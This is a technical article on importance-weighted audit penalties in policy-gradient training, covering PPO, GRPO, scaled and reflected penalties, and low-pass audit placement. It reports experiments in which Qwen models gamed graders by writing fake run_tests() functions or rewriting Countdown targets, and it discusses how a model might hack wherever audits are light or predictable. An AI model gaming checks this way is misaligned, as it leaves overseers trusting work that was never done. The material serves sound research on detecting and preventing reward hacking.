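# Importance-weighted audit penalties in policy-gradient training

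## Audits, penalties and how a policy gradient uses them

An importance-weighted audit penalty punishes cheating in reinforcement learning when inspecting every output is impractical. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce many responses, scoring each with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward usually comes from a quick check that runs on every response, either an automatic test or a second model acting as judge. A model trained this way can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

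One remedy is to run an audit, a slower and more reliable check, on a small random share of the responses and penalize the violations it finds. To make up for the violations in unaudited responses, the training program divides each penalty by the probability of an audit. If one response in fifty is audited, the penalty for a caught violation is fifty times what it would be if every response were audited, so the average penalty is the same. There is still dispute over how a training algorithm handles a penalty that is correct on average but either absent or very large in any single case.

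### A model that writes its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, a research post from December 2025, describes an unusually clean case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A function called run_tests() held the test cases, and each prompt stated that this function would evaluate the solution. But if the model's answer contained its own run_tests(), the grader ran that version instead of the real one. The researchers did not tell the model about this flaw, which they think is of a kind people could easily introduce by accident.

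Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it had found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Some of its fake test functions returned immediately without testing anything, while others checked a few hard-coded answers or printed the results instead of comparing them. A model trained the same way without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time, so a misread prompt is a poor explanation for the cheating.

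In this case the quick check is the call to run_tests(), whoever wrote that function, and the audit is the problem's genuine test suite. A hack is a response that passes the quick check but fails the audit. In *SimHack* (2026), which uses the same loophole, a response earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the genuine tests or the check that the loophole exposes. Broken code with a fake test function therefore earns 3.5, the same as an honest solution. Correct answers that also overwrite the tests are an awkward case because they pass the audit but show the same behavior that produces hacks.

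Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, train in the same environment and call the two checks the weak and the strong verifier. They run the strong verifier only on responses that have passed the weak one. This makes sense because a response that has already failed holds no undeserved reward. They also acknowledge that they could run the genuine tests on every response here, so the scarcity of audits in their experiments is a design choice. Audits would be scarce in practice if each one took, say, an hour of an expert's time. The problem also arises outside code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, uses both the coding environment and a medical conversation in which part of the reward goes to sycophancy.

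Partial audits try to match the results of a full audit, which covers every response that passes the initial check. One experiment suggests that this benchmark is worth matching. *Steering RL Training* used the genuine tests to identify hacks and gave each one a penalty equal to the reward for correctness. Hacking stayed near 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The paper describes the second result as a surprise and does not claim to explain it.

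### From a reward to a gradient

Whether a fine for one response in fifty can do the same work depends on how the reward enters training. The model under training defines a policy: for any prompt, a probability for each possible response. Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of response y and R(y) for its reward. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

with the sum running over every response the model could give. Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the list of rates at which J changes as each weight changes. The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so only π gets differentiated:

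∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

No computer can sum over all possible texts. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself produces:

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ].

This is the policy gradient. The E stands for the average over the policy's own responses, which the trainer estimates by sampling responses, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averaging the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the general version for a sequence of actions. A language model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the simplest algorithms, the same reward multiplies every token's log-probability.

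The reward appears in the policy-gradient formula only as a multiplier. The trainer never differentiates the check that produced the reward, so the check can be a test suite, a human opinion or a random audit without any change to the formula. Because the gradient is linear in the reward, replacing a fixed penalty with a random one that has the same average leaves the average gradient unchanged.

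### Baselines, bias and variance

The trainer has only an estimate of the gradient, which can have both bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true quantity and the average of the estimate over all possible samples. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. Averaging over n independent responses divides the variance by n but does not change any bias in the individual terms. Liu, in the course notes *Policy Gradients*, describes the policy-gradient estimate as "unbiased but usually high variance".

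Part of that variance comes from the arbitrary zero point of the reward. Stanford CS 224R's 2026 lecture *Policy Gradients* uses the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward speed. Its attempts include falling forwards, stumbling forwards, walking and running. All four earn a positive reward, so the plain estimate raises the probability of all four, including the fall. Subtracting the average reward from each gives the below-average attempts a negative multiplier, so the update lowers their probability.

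The number subtracted is the baseline, b. It may look like tampering with the objective. It isn't, at least on average, because the baseline's contribution to the gradient is

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇(1) = 0.

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that b not depend on which response the trainer sampled, but b may depend on the prompt.

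A toy case shows how much subtracting a baseline can reduce variance. Take a policy with a single weight and two possible responses, each with probability one half, where the usual logistic formula makes ∇log π equal to +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Let the rewards be 11 and 10. Without a baseline, a single sample yields an estimate of either 5.5 or −5. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but each estimate misses it by 5.25, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the two estimates are 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal 0.25, so the variance is zero. In real problems, a baseline still reduces the variance but doesn't eliminate it. The best constant baseline, as Liu notes, is in general a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that people don't compute in practice.

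The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms recur in the literature on audits, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy. For language models, the value function is usually a second copy of the network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. This prediction serves as the baseline.

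PPO also makes several updates from each batch of responses. Strictly speaking, the plain policy gradient allows only one, because its formula averages over responses from the current policy and each update changes the policy. PPO corrects for this change by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. The ratio starts at 1 for every batch and moves away from 1 as the updates accumulate. According to Lambert, one to four updates per batch is common for language models.

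Without a limit, such a scheme can change the policy too much. PPO therefore clips the probability ratio. Once an update has moved a token's probability by a set fraction in the direction of its advantage, the objective becomes flat and that token stops contributing to the gradient. Schulman and colleagues suggest a fraction of 0.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with that setting averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit on the ratio averaged −0.39.

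PPO's ratio and dividing a penalty by the audit probability are both forms of importance weighting, so they are easy to confuse. The ratio corrects for changes in the policy since it produced the data, while the audit weight corrects for responses that nobody checked.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function, which saves the memory that a second network would need. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same prompt, commonly 16, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline for each. A response's advantage therefore depends on the other responses in its group, so an ordinary answer gets a large positive advantage in a bad group and a negative one in a good group. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a penalty for a fake test function also applies to the legitimate code around it.

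Strictly, the group mean violates the condition on baselines, because it includes the reward of the response being scored. An exactly unbiased baseline would use the mean of the other responses only. The difference is slight, since Lambert shows that using the group mean only multiplies the advantage by a constant, which is 15/16 for a group of 16, so the average update keeps the same direction. Many versions of GRPO then divide by the group's standard deviation (the square root of the variance of its rewards), which is not a constant factor because it changes from group to group. Without this division, the result is the centered advantage.

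### The steps between a reward and a weight change

A penalty enters training as part of a reward, and several operations may act on it before any weight moves. In the usual order they are:

1. Reward clipping cuts any reward outside a fixed range back to the edge of that range.
2. The trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage.
3. Normalization divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group or the batch.
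4. Ratio clipping stops the push on a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction of that push.
5. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit.
6. The optimizer, most often one called Adam, converts the gradient into a change of weights, scaling each weight's step by a running record of its recent gradients.

Few training set-ups use all six. The order matters for audits because the argument from averages holds at the top of the list but also needs to hold for the rest of it. Li and colleagues point out, for instance, that gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers such as Adam are nonlinear, so a gradient with the right average may not produce weight changes with the right average.

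### A running example

The proposals can be compared using one set of numbers. A batch has 16 prompts with 16 responses each, 256 responses in all. *Steering RL Training* and Li and colleagues both used this batch for LeetCode. The reward is simpler than theirs: 1 for passing the check run on every response and 0 for failing it. Hacks make up 5% of the responses, about 13 per batch. The audit probability p is 2%, and the audit makes no mistakes.

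The target penalty F, the amount by which a full audit would lower a hack's reward, is 2. It lowers that reward from 1 to −1, which is as far below a failure's reward of 0 as a pass's reward is above it. Under partial audits, the trainer subtracts the scaled penalty F/p = 2/0.02 = 100 only when it catches a hack.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest pass, with or without an audit | 1 |
| Failure | 0 |
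| Hack that no audit reaches | 1 |
| Hack under a full audit | −1 |
| Hack caught by a partial audit, scaled penalty | −99 |

An audit probability of 2% is low compared with the experiments by Li and colleagues, who audited about 30% of the passing responses in their main comparisons and 10% in some other runs. If a batch contains 13 hacks and each has a 2% chance of being caught, the trainer catches at least one hack in roughly one batch out of four and applies no penalty in the other three.

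In a group of 16 responses, eight pass, and one of those eight is a hack. Without an audit, the mean reward is 0.5 and the hack has the same centered advantage as the seven honest solutions, +0.5, so the update reinforces the fake test function as strongly as the working code. A full audit would lower the hack's reward to −1 and the group mean to 0.375, giving the hack an advantage of −1.375 and the honest solutions +0.625. At an audit probability of 2%, the hack is not audited 49 times out of 50 on average and keeps its advantage of +0.5. When it is audited, its reward is −99.

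## The case for dividing the penalty by the audit probability

A reward of −99 for one fake test function is proportionate on average, because only one hack in fifty receives it. The average reward of a hack is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1, the same as under a full audit.

The rest of the group also gets the same average advantages as under a full audit. When the trainer catches the hack, the group mean falls to −5.75, so the hack's advantage is −93.25, each honest solution's is +6.75 and each failure's is +5.75. Weighting these advantages by 2% and those without an audit by 98% gives averages of −1.375 for the hack, +0.625 for an honest solution and −0.375 for a failure.

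Dividing the penalty by the audit probability lets a trainer who can audit only one response in fifty give the model, on average, the same incentives as a full audit. The trainer doesn't need to know where the hacks are, what they look like or how common they are. Honest solutions lose no reward, because an audit that finds no violation doesn't change the reward.

### What the cheap check cannot reveal

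The method works without knowing where the hacks are, which matters because the cheap check does not help find them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with swapped labels. In the first case, some of the responses that the cheap check would accept are correct and the rest are hacks. In the second, every correct response in that group becomes a hack and every hack becomes correct. The cheap check gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same responses, updates and logs. A program that uses only those logs must therefore make the same guess about a given response in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

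Because of the same swap, no correction based on the logs is guaranteed to work. A correction that made hacks rarer and correct answers more common under one labeling would do the reverse under the other.

The result concerns guarantees, so it is less discouraging for any particular task. Someone who knows that a LeetCode solution should not define run_tests() can search for that name. But this knowledge comes from outside the training record, and it helps only with hacks that somebody has thought of. Random audits also add outside information, and they reach unfamiliar hacks at the same rate as familiar ones.

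### The proof

Fix a response y that has passed the cheap check. Let h be 1 if the response is a hack and 0 if it is not. Let Z be 1 if the trainer audits it and 0 if not, where the trainer draws Z at random with probability p of a 1. The reward after the draw is

R′ = R − (F/p) Z h.

The average of Z/p over the draw is

E[Z/p] = p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1.

With the response fixed, R, F and h are constants, so the average reward is

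E[R′ | y] = R − F h × E[Z/p] = R − F h.

This is the reward that a full audit would assign. Because the policy gradient is linear in the reward, the equality carries over to the gradient:

E[R′ ∇log π(y)] = E[(R − F h) ∇log π(y)],

and the right-hand side is the policy gradient under a full audit.

The proof holds for any audit probability p, whether 50% or 0.01%, though in the running example the scaled penalty at 0.01% would be 20,000. The proof covers only the average gradient, and the gradient from a single batch can be very far from that average, which is the method's main drawback.

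The audit probability can also differ between responses, as long as the trainer divides each penalty by that response's own audit probability. Suppose a crude scanner flags some responses, and the trainer audits 10% of the flagged ones and 1% of the others. A caught hack then receives a penalty of 20 if the scanner flagged it and 200 if it did not, so the average penalty per hack, caught or not, is 2 in both cases. Because this average does not depend on the flag, a bad scanner wastes audits but does not bias the gradient.

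### Penalties inside a group

GRPO adds a complication, because a penalty on one response changes the advantage of every other response in its group. Li and colleagues handle this with a lemma about centered advantages. Write p_i for the probability of an audit of response i, and C_i for the amount the trainer subtracts if the audit finds a hack. The expected reward of each hack then falls by p_i C_i. For a group of K responses, the expected centered advantage is

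E[A_i] = E[r_i] − (1/K) Σ E[r_j].

The audits affect this expression only through each hack's product p_i C_i. A penalty of 100 at a 2% audit probability therefore produces the same expected gradient as a penalty of 20 at 10% or 2 at 100%.

The lemma does not require the audits to be independent. A trainer could audit either a whole group or none of it, which might save work if the genuine tests for each problem take long to set up. The expected gradient would be the same as with separate draws, and only the noise would differ.

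The lemma also implies that auditing at random without scaling the penalty multiplies the effective penalty by the audit probability. In the running example, a penalty of 2 at an audit probability of 2% has the same expected gradient as a full audit with a penalty of 0.04 per hack. A hack would still earn 0.96 on average, almost as much as an honest solution.

### Where the proof can fail

Every hack must have some chance of being audited, because no weight can make up for a probability of zero. If the audit program cannot run very long solutions and the trainer skips them, hacks in short solutions get an average reward of −1 while hacks in long ones keep their reward of 1. Training then moves the model toward long hacks. A rule such as "audit the most suspicious 2%" has the same defect, because it gives some responses an audit probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.

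A minimum audit probability for every response would remove this problem, because every hack would then have some chance of being audited. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar minimum to limit variance in a related setting, where a program chooses among several actions and learns only the reward of the action it chose. Responses that fail the quick check don't need a minimum.

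The trainer also has to know p, which is usually easy because the trainer's own program makes the draw. Many other applications of the method lack that advantage. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports thousands of experiments on judging one policy from data that another policy had produced. The probabilities behind such data may be unknown, and when the estimates were poor, the weighted methods did worse than simple ones based on regression.

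The p used in an audit program can also be wrong. If half the audits crash without returning a verdict, the true audit probability in the running example is 1%. The average penalty is then 1 instead of 2, so a hack earns 0 on average, the same as an honest failure.

The draw must also not depend on anything the trainer left out when setting p. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states this formally for a program that decides which labels to request. The probability of requesting a label may depend on the current input and on the whole record so far, including earlier labels and draws. But given all of that, the draw must be independent of the current label.

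A human auditor who skips responses that look tedious violates this condition. If hacks tend to look tedious, the auditor checks fewer than 2% of them even when the overall audit rate is exactly 2%, and the trainer can't detect this from the recorded value of p. A predictable schedule also violates the condition. If the trainer always audits the same one problem in fifty, the overall rate is still 2%, but each problem's rate is either 0 or 1, and the model can learn to hack the other forty-nine.

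Dividing by the audit probability does not correct errors in the audits themselves, because it reproduces the average penalty of a full audit, mistakes included. If the audit wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions as hacks, an honest solution loses 0.1 on average under either a full or a partial audit, but under the partial audit each wrongly flagged solution takes the whole penalty of 100 at once. If the audit misses one hack in ten at random, the average penalty for a hack falls from 2 to 1.8, which the trainer can correct by raising F.

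Blind spots are worse, because if the audit never recognizes a certain type of hack, that type keeps its full reward whatever the value of F. Moya and colleagues exclude systematic label errors from their version of the proof, and Li and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the model toward the hacks it misses. A full audit has the same weakness, so this is an objection to the audit more than to the scaling.

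Finally, every operation applied to the reward after the audit has to be linear, meaning that it only adds rewards together or multiplies them by constants. Subtracting a group mean is linear, but dividing by the group's standard deviation is not, because a large penalty changes the divisor. Li and colleagues show that their lemma fails under this division. Reward clipping and ratio clipping are also nonlinear.

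Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only one update from a given policy. After a hack goes unaudited or receives the enlarged penalty, the weights differ from those a full audit would have produced, so the next batch comes from a different model. A gradient that is correct on average at every step therefore doesn't ensure that a training run produces the same model as full auditing would, even on average.

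### The history of the weighting

Statisticians used this weighting long before language models existed. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. To estimate a region's total harvest, for instance, a surveyor can divide each sampled farm's harvest by that farm's chance of selection and add the results. A farm with a one-in-fifty chance then counts as fifty farms. Some statisticians also credit a 1951 paper by Narain, as in *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014).

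In an audit, the population is the batch of responses, and the quantity to estimate is the total penalty that a full audit would impose. A caught hack with an audit probability of 2% represents fifty hacks, 49 of which the trainer presumably missed.

Research on online prediction used the same device for a problem very close to partial audits. Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem in 1997, and Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz studied it in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005). A forecaster predicts a sequence one element at a time and learns the true value only by asking for it, which he may not do often. According to *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020), the forecaster in the 2005 paper asks with a constant probability. The 2020 paper estimates the loss as (ℓ/q) Q, where ℓ is the true loss, q is the probability of asking, and Q is 1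 if the program asked and 0 otherwise. Replacing the loss with the penalty gives the audit formula.

Other versions let the probability vary between labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) weights each requested label by one over the probability of requesting it. In the 2020 paper, that probability depends on how much the label could affect the comparison between the candidate models. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, because the label could not favor one over another.

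Some evidence from this field suggests that a learner can do well with few labels. In the simulations of *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), a forecaster that chose when to request a label performed about as well as one that saw every label, while collecting far fewer. This is somewhat encouraging for partial audits, but these forecasters were built to work with missing labels, whereas PPO and GRPO were not designed for scaled penalties.

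Moya and colleagues apply the weighting to reward hacking, to estimate the gradient of the probability that the model produces a hack. In their estimator, each audited hack contributes its ∇log π(y) divided by its audit probability, and every other response contributes zero. The trainer then divides the sum by the number of responses generated, audited or not. Their proof is the one above and has the same limits.

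Their estimator and the scaled penalty are closely related. For n responses,

(1/n) Σ [R − (F/p) Z h] ∇log π(y) = (1/n) Σ R ∇log π(y) − F × (1/n) Σ (Z h/p) ∇log π(y).

The last sum, divided by n, is Moya and colleagues' estimate of the gradient of the hack probability. Putting a scaled penalty in the reward therefore has the same effect as subtracting F times that estimate from the ordinary gradient, as long as no later step treats the two differently. Moya and colleagues keep them separate and apply the estimate as a correction outside the reward.

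### The deterrence condition

A shorter argument about incentives also leads to 1/p. Suppose a hack gains G compared with whatever the model would otherwise have done, and a caught hack costs P. The hack's average payoff is G − pP, so it doesn't pay when

pP ≥ G, or P ≥ G/p.

In the running example, a model that hacks a problem it cannot solve gets 1 instead of 0, so G is 1 and the penalty has to be at least 50. At exactly 50, a hack and an honest failure both average 0, so training favors neither on average. The scaled penalty of 100 is twice the minimum because the target penalty F is twice the gain G. In general, F/p meets the deterrence condition whenever F is at least G.

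The gain from hacking depends on the reward the model would have received otherwise. If the model would have solved the problem anyway, hacking gains nothing and any penalty is enough. The trainer cannot tell whether this is true of a given response, so it is safer to assume the largest gain, the full difference between the rewards for passing and failing.

This arithmetic fits one pair of results from Li and colleagues. They trained a second model in Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number but can cheat by changing the target in its solution file. Passing the simple check earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure earns 0.2, so a hack gains 1. The target penalty was 2, and the trainer audited about 28% of the passing responses.

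Without scaling, random audits at that rate reduce a hack's reward by only 0.56 on average, which is less than the gain from hacking. In the one run that audited random groups this way, hacks rose from a quarter of responses at the start to about half by the last ten steps. With scaling, a caught hack lost about 7.1 and ended with a reward of −5.94. Hacking fell below 1% in all three runs with scaling, though the final models were less accurate than those trained with a rival method. These results are consistent with the deterrence condition, but the comparison is rough because the unscaled result comes from a single run and the two designs differed in more than the size of the penalty.

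### Anticipating a penalty and learning from one

Deterrence usually means discouraging someone who knows the rules. A commuter who knows that inspectors check one ticket in fifty and charge a fine of 200 can work out that dodging a fare of 3 costs 4 on average. So the commuter buys a ticket without ever having met an inspector. The fine has to be credible for this to work, even if nobody ever pays it.

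The policy gradient contains no calculation of this kind. The weights change only in response to the rewards that sampled responses received, so a penalty that the trainer never imposes has no effect. The model in *Steering RL Training* initially attempts a hack in 0.09% of its responses, or about once in every four batches of 256. A full audit would penalize the first successful hack. At an audit probability of 2%, if hacking stayed at its initial rate, the first catch would take about 217 batches on average, which is longer than the 200-step training run.

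The penalty is still correct on average, because it is fifty times as large in the few runs where an audit catches an early hack. But a trainer normally has only one run, and in most runs the update would reinforce the early hacks with no penalty to offset the reward. An agent that anticipated the penalty would not go through this early period.

A language model might do some of both. If a prompt or a training document stated the audit rate and the penalty, the model might take them into account as the commuter does, or it might look for signs that a given response would escape an audit. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues tested learning from sampled penalties through rewards and gradients, so they don't show how a model would respond to being told its audit rate.

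Scaling the penalty has an advantage if a model learns to predict how likely an audit is, from a stated rate or from its own experience. With a fixed penalty P, hacking increases expected reward wherever the audit probability is below G/P, so training favors a model that behaves well under heavy auditing and cheats under light auditing. With a scaled penalty, the average penalty for a hack is F at every audit rate above zero, so predicting the rate doesn't help the model unless it can find responses that are never audited.

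## The case for a moderate penalty and better-placed audits

Scaling the penalty matches a full audit on average, but it requires a rare penalty of 100. Li and colleagues prefer to give up this match and keep the penalty fairly small at any audit probability. Their trainer concentrates its audits on the groups where training would most reinforce an uncaught hack. Hacks in other groups keep their full reward and nothing compensates for them, so the update is biased. That may be acceptable, because the update needs to push the model away from hacking but doesn't have to equal the one from a full audit.

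### A penalty that reverses the push

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure is too lenient, as a group of four responses can show. If one response is a hack and the other three are failures, the rewards without an audit are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The hack then has a centered advantage of +0.75, and each failure has −0.25.

If the trainer audits the hack and lowers its reward to 0, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the weights and the model is as likely to hack as before. If the trainer lowers the reward to −1 instead, the mean becomes −0.25, and each advantage keeps its size but changes sign, to −0.75 for the hack and +0.25 for each failure.

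Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty. If a pass earns a reward of a and a failure earns b, a caught hack earns 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In the running example this is −1, the same as under a full audit, because the trainer doesn't divide the penalty by the audit probability.

The reversal is exact only if every pass in the group is a hack and every other response earns b. In the earlier group with one hack, seven honest solutions and eight failures, the reflected penalty moves the hack's advantage from +0.5 to −1.375, well past the −0.5 of an exact reversal. A reward of about −0.07 would give −0.5, but the trainer could calculate that reward only after auditing all eight passes.

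### Hacks with few passing siblings

The reflected penalty alone does not make up for missed hacks. If the trainer audits a random third of the passes, a hack earns 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 on average, which is more than the 0 an honest failure earns. To discourage hacking at this budget, the audits have to remove more of the push toward hacking than auditing a random third does.

When few of a hack's siblings (the other responses to the same prompt) pass, the group mean is low, so the hack's advantage is large. The table shows three groups of 16 in which every response that passes is a hack. Hack mass is the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by the group size.

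| Passes in the group | Advantage of each uncaught hack | Hack mass without an audit | Hack mass after auditing every pass | Reduction per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.875 | +0.109 | −0.109 | 0.109 |
| 4 | +0.75 | +0.188 | −0.188 | 0.094 |
| 12 | +0.25 | +0.188 | −0.188 | 0.031 |

The groups with four and twelve passes have the same hack mass, but reversing the first takes four audits and reversing the second takes twelve. A budget of one third of the 18 passes is six audits, just enough for the groups with two and four passes. Auditing those two groups lowers the total hack mass from +0.484 to −0.109. Auditing each pass at random with a probability of one third would lower it to +0.161 on average.

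Li and colleagues' method follows from this arithmetic. The trainer sorts the groups in a batch by number of passes and audits every pass in the group with the fewest, then in the next group, until it has used its budget. If the next group has more passes than there are audits left, the trainer audits the whole group with a probability that keeps the average number of audits equal to the budget. With a budget of five audits in the example, it would audit the group with two passes and then, with probability 3/4, the group with four.

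Pass counts are available during training, but they don't show which passes are hacks. If the groups with two and four passes contained only honest solutions, all six audits would find no hacks, and the hacks in the largest group would keep their reward. The method therefore depends on hacks being reasonably common among the passes of low-pass groups. This is plausible because few passes usually mean a hard problem, and a model gains most from cheating on problems it can't solve.

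Experiments on LeetCode problems provide some evidence for this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model on problem sets of different difficulty. Without any monitoring, it learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Li and colleagues sorted problems by how often their starting model solved them. That model wrote its own tests in 30% of responses to the hardest third and 15% of responses to the easiest third.

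Li and colleagues also prove that, for a single batch from a fixed model, low-pass audits are optimal among rules that audit all of a group or none of it, choose groups by pass count only, give every caught hack the same reward and keep to the same average budget. The result requires two further conditions. The mix of hacks and honest solutions in a group can be random, but its distribution may depend only on the pass count, and the average reduction in hack mass per audit must not rise with the pass count. The proof is the same as for filling a bag of limited weight with divisible goods, where it is best to take the goods worth most per kilo first.

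Real groups may not meet the last condition, so Li and colleagues compared the rules on samples from both their environments. Low-pass audits gave the best possible result in 123 of 144 comparisons and came within about 0.0004 of it in the rest. The theorem does not cover rules that audit part of a group or that enlarge a group's correction to make up for a low audit probability.

### The two environments

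Li and colleagues tested the method in the LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) built the second environment to make hacking easy to measure. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can rewrite either file.

Qwen2.5-3B was one of two models, out of eight in that paper, that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. In its final evaluation, it cheated on about 60% of the problems, always by changing the target to match an expression it could compute. The audit checks the expression against the original numbers and target, which takes almost no compute.

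| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Weights trained | A small added set (LoRA) | All |
| Prompts × responses per batch | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for a pass | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for an ordinary failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for a malformed response | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected reward for a caught hack | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |
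| Hacks at the start | 24.2% of responses | 25.4% of responses |

Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already learned to hack in unaudited training. Unless noted otherwise, the trainer divided advantages by the group's standard deviation. It also clipped probability ratios at 0.2 and gradient lengths at 1.

Before each comparison, Li and colleagues recorded the methods, the main measure and the decision rule in a dated log. Runs in the same comparison shared a random seed, so they received the same prompts in the same order. The main comparisons used three seeds, but many others used only one.

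### Low-pass audits against random ones

In LeetCode, low-pass audits almost eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds. Over the last ten steps, hacks made up at most 0.16% of responses. The figure was 36% to 52% when the trainer used the same reflected penalty and budget rule but took the groups in random order. Auditing single responses at random left the figure at 46% to 56%, about the same as the 53% in a run without audits.

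The deterrence condition predicts that these random audits would fail, because a hack in LeetCode gains 3 over an ordinary failure and loses only 1.98 on average to the audits. The comparison therefore shows that placement matters when the penalty is fixed, but it isn't evidence against random audits with a scaled penalty, which would lower a caught hack's reward by about 18.

Low-pass audits were also more likely to catch hacks. In the first five steps, when the models were still similar, 55% to 63% of low-pass audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in random groups. Low-pass auditing also took fewer audits in total. The audit budget is a share of the passes, so the trainer needs fewer audits once the hacks disappear. Over 40 steps, it made about 1,350 low-pass audits per run, roughly half as many as with random groups.

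The difference carried over to 119 test problems. Models trained with random group audits hacked in 49% to 62% of their responses, up from 14.9% at the start, while models trained with low-pass audits hacked in at most 0.3%. Accuracy did not differ detectably, but the models trained with random audits overwrote the tests even when they could solve the problem. In the last ten training steps, 84% to 95% of their responses contained a replacement test function, compared with less than 0.4% with low-pass audits.

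In Countdown-Code, hacking rose in the single run with unscaled audits of random groups. Low-pass audits with the same seed reduced it to 0.08% of responses, and the model trained with them also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the test problems.

Random audits can work with a different kind of correction. Moya and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence, using a simple check that covered only the last two digits. They audited a random quarter of the passing responses and applied their gradient correction outside the reward. The model reached 95.2% correct answers on test prompts, compared with 2.2% without audits and 97.2% with a full audit. An adaptation by Li and colleagues failed in Countdown-Code, where hacks reached 65% of responses, but they had changed the method considerably because the original version broke the model in a single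 step.

### The reward for a caught hack

Better-placed audits didn't reduce hacking when a caught hack received only the reward of a failure. In single-seed LeetCode runs with eight groups audited per step, late hacking under the failure reward was 46% when the trainer audited the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when it chose groups at random. When the trainer audited the groups with the fewest passes and used the reflected penalty, late hacking was 0.04%.

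Even a full audit was unreliable with the failure reward. Across three seeds, hacks made up 21%, 1.4% and 8.4% of responses in the last ten steps. With the reflected penalty there were none in any seed.

The rewards may explain this. If a caught hack gets the same reward as a failure, a fake test function doesn't change the reward for a fully audited response. A wrong solution gets 0.5 and a correct one gets the full 3.5, with or without the fake test, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from writing one. The reflected penalty lowers the reward when a wrong solution contains a fake test.

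The exact size of the penalty seems to matter less than whether it leaves a caught hack with a lower reward than a failure. In one LeetCode run, low-pass audits still suppressed hacking when a caught hack earned −0.25 instead of −2.5. Standard-deviation normalization may have helped, since it enlarges small reward differences within a group.

### Predicting a run from its starting point

Li and colleagues also asked whether they could predict how a run would end from its hack mass at the start. They had the starting model answer about 1,000 prompts and calculated the expected hack mass under each audit method. They predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of responses in the last ten steps if this value was negative, and stay at 10% or more if it was positive.

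The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. It was recorded in advance for 16 of the 39, and was right in 13 of those. The other three ended between the two thresholds, with hack rates of 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

This is good support for hack mass as a rough guide, but the record looks stronger than it is. The 39 runs include easy cases, such as full audits and no audit at all, and many of the others used closely related methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the predictions with a simple baseline. The deterrence condition alone would have predicted that the unscaled random audits would fail.

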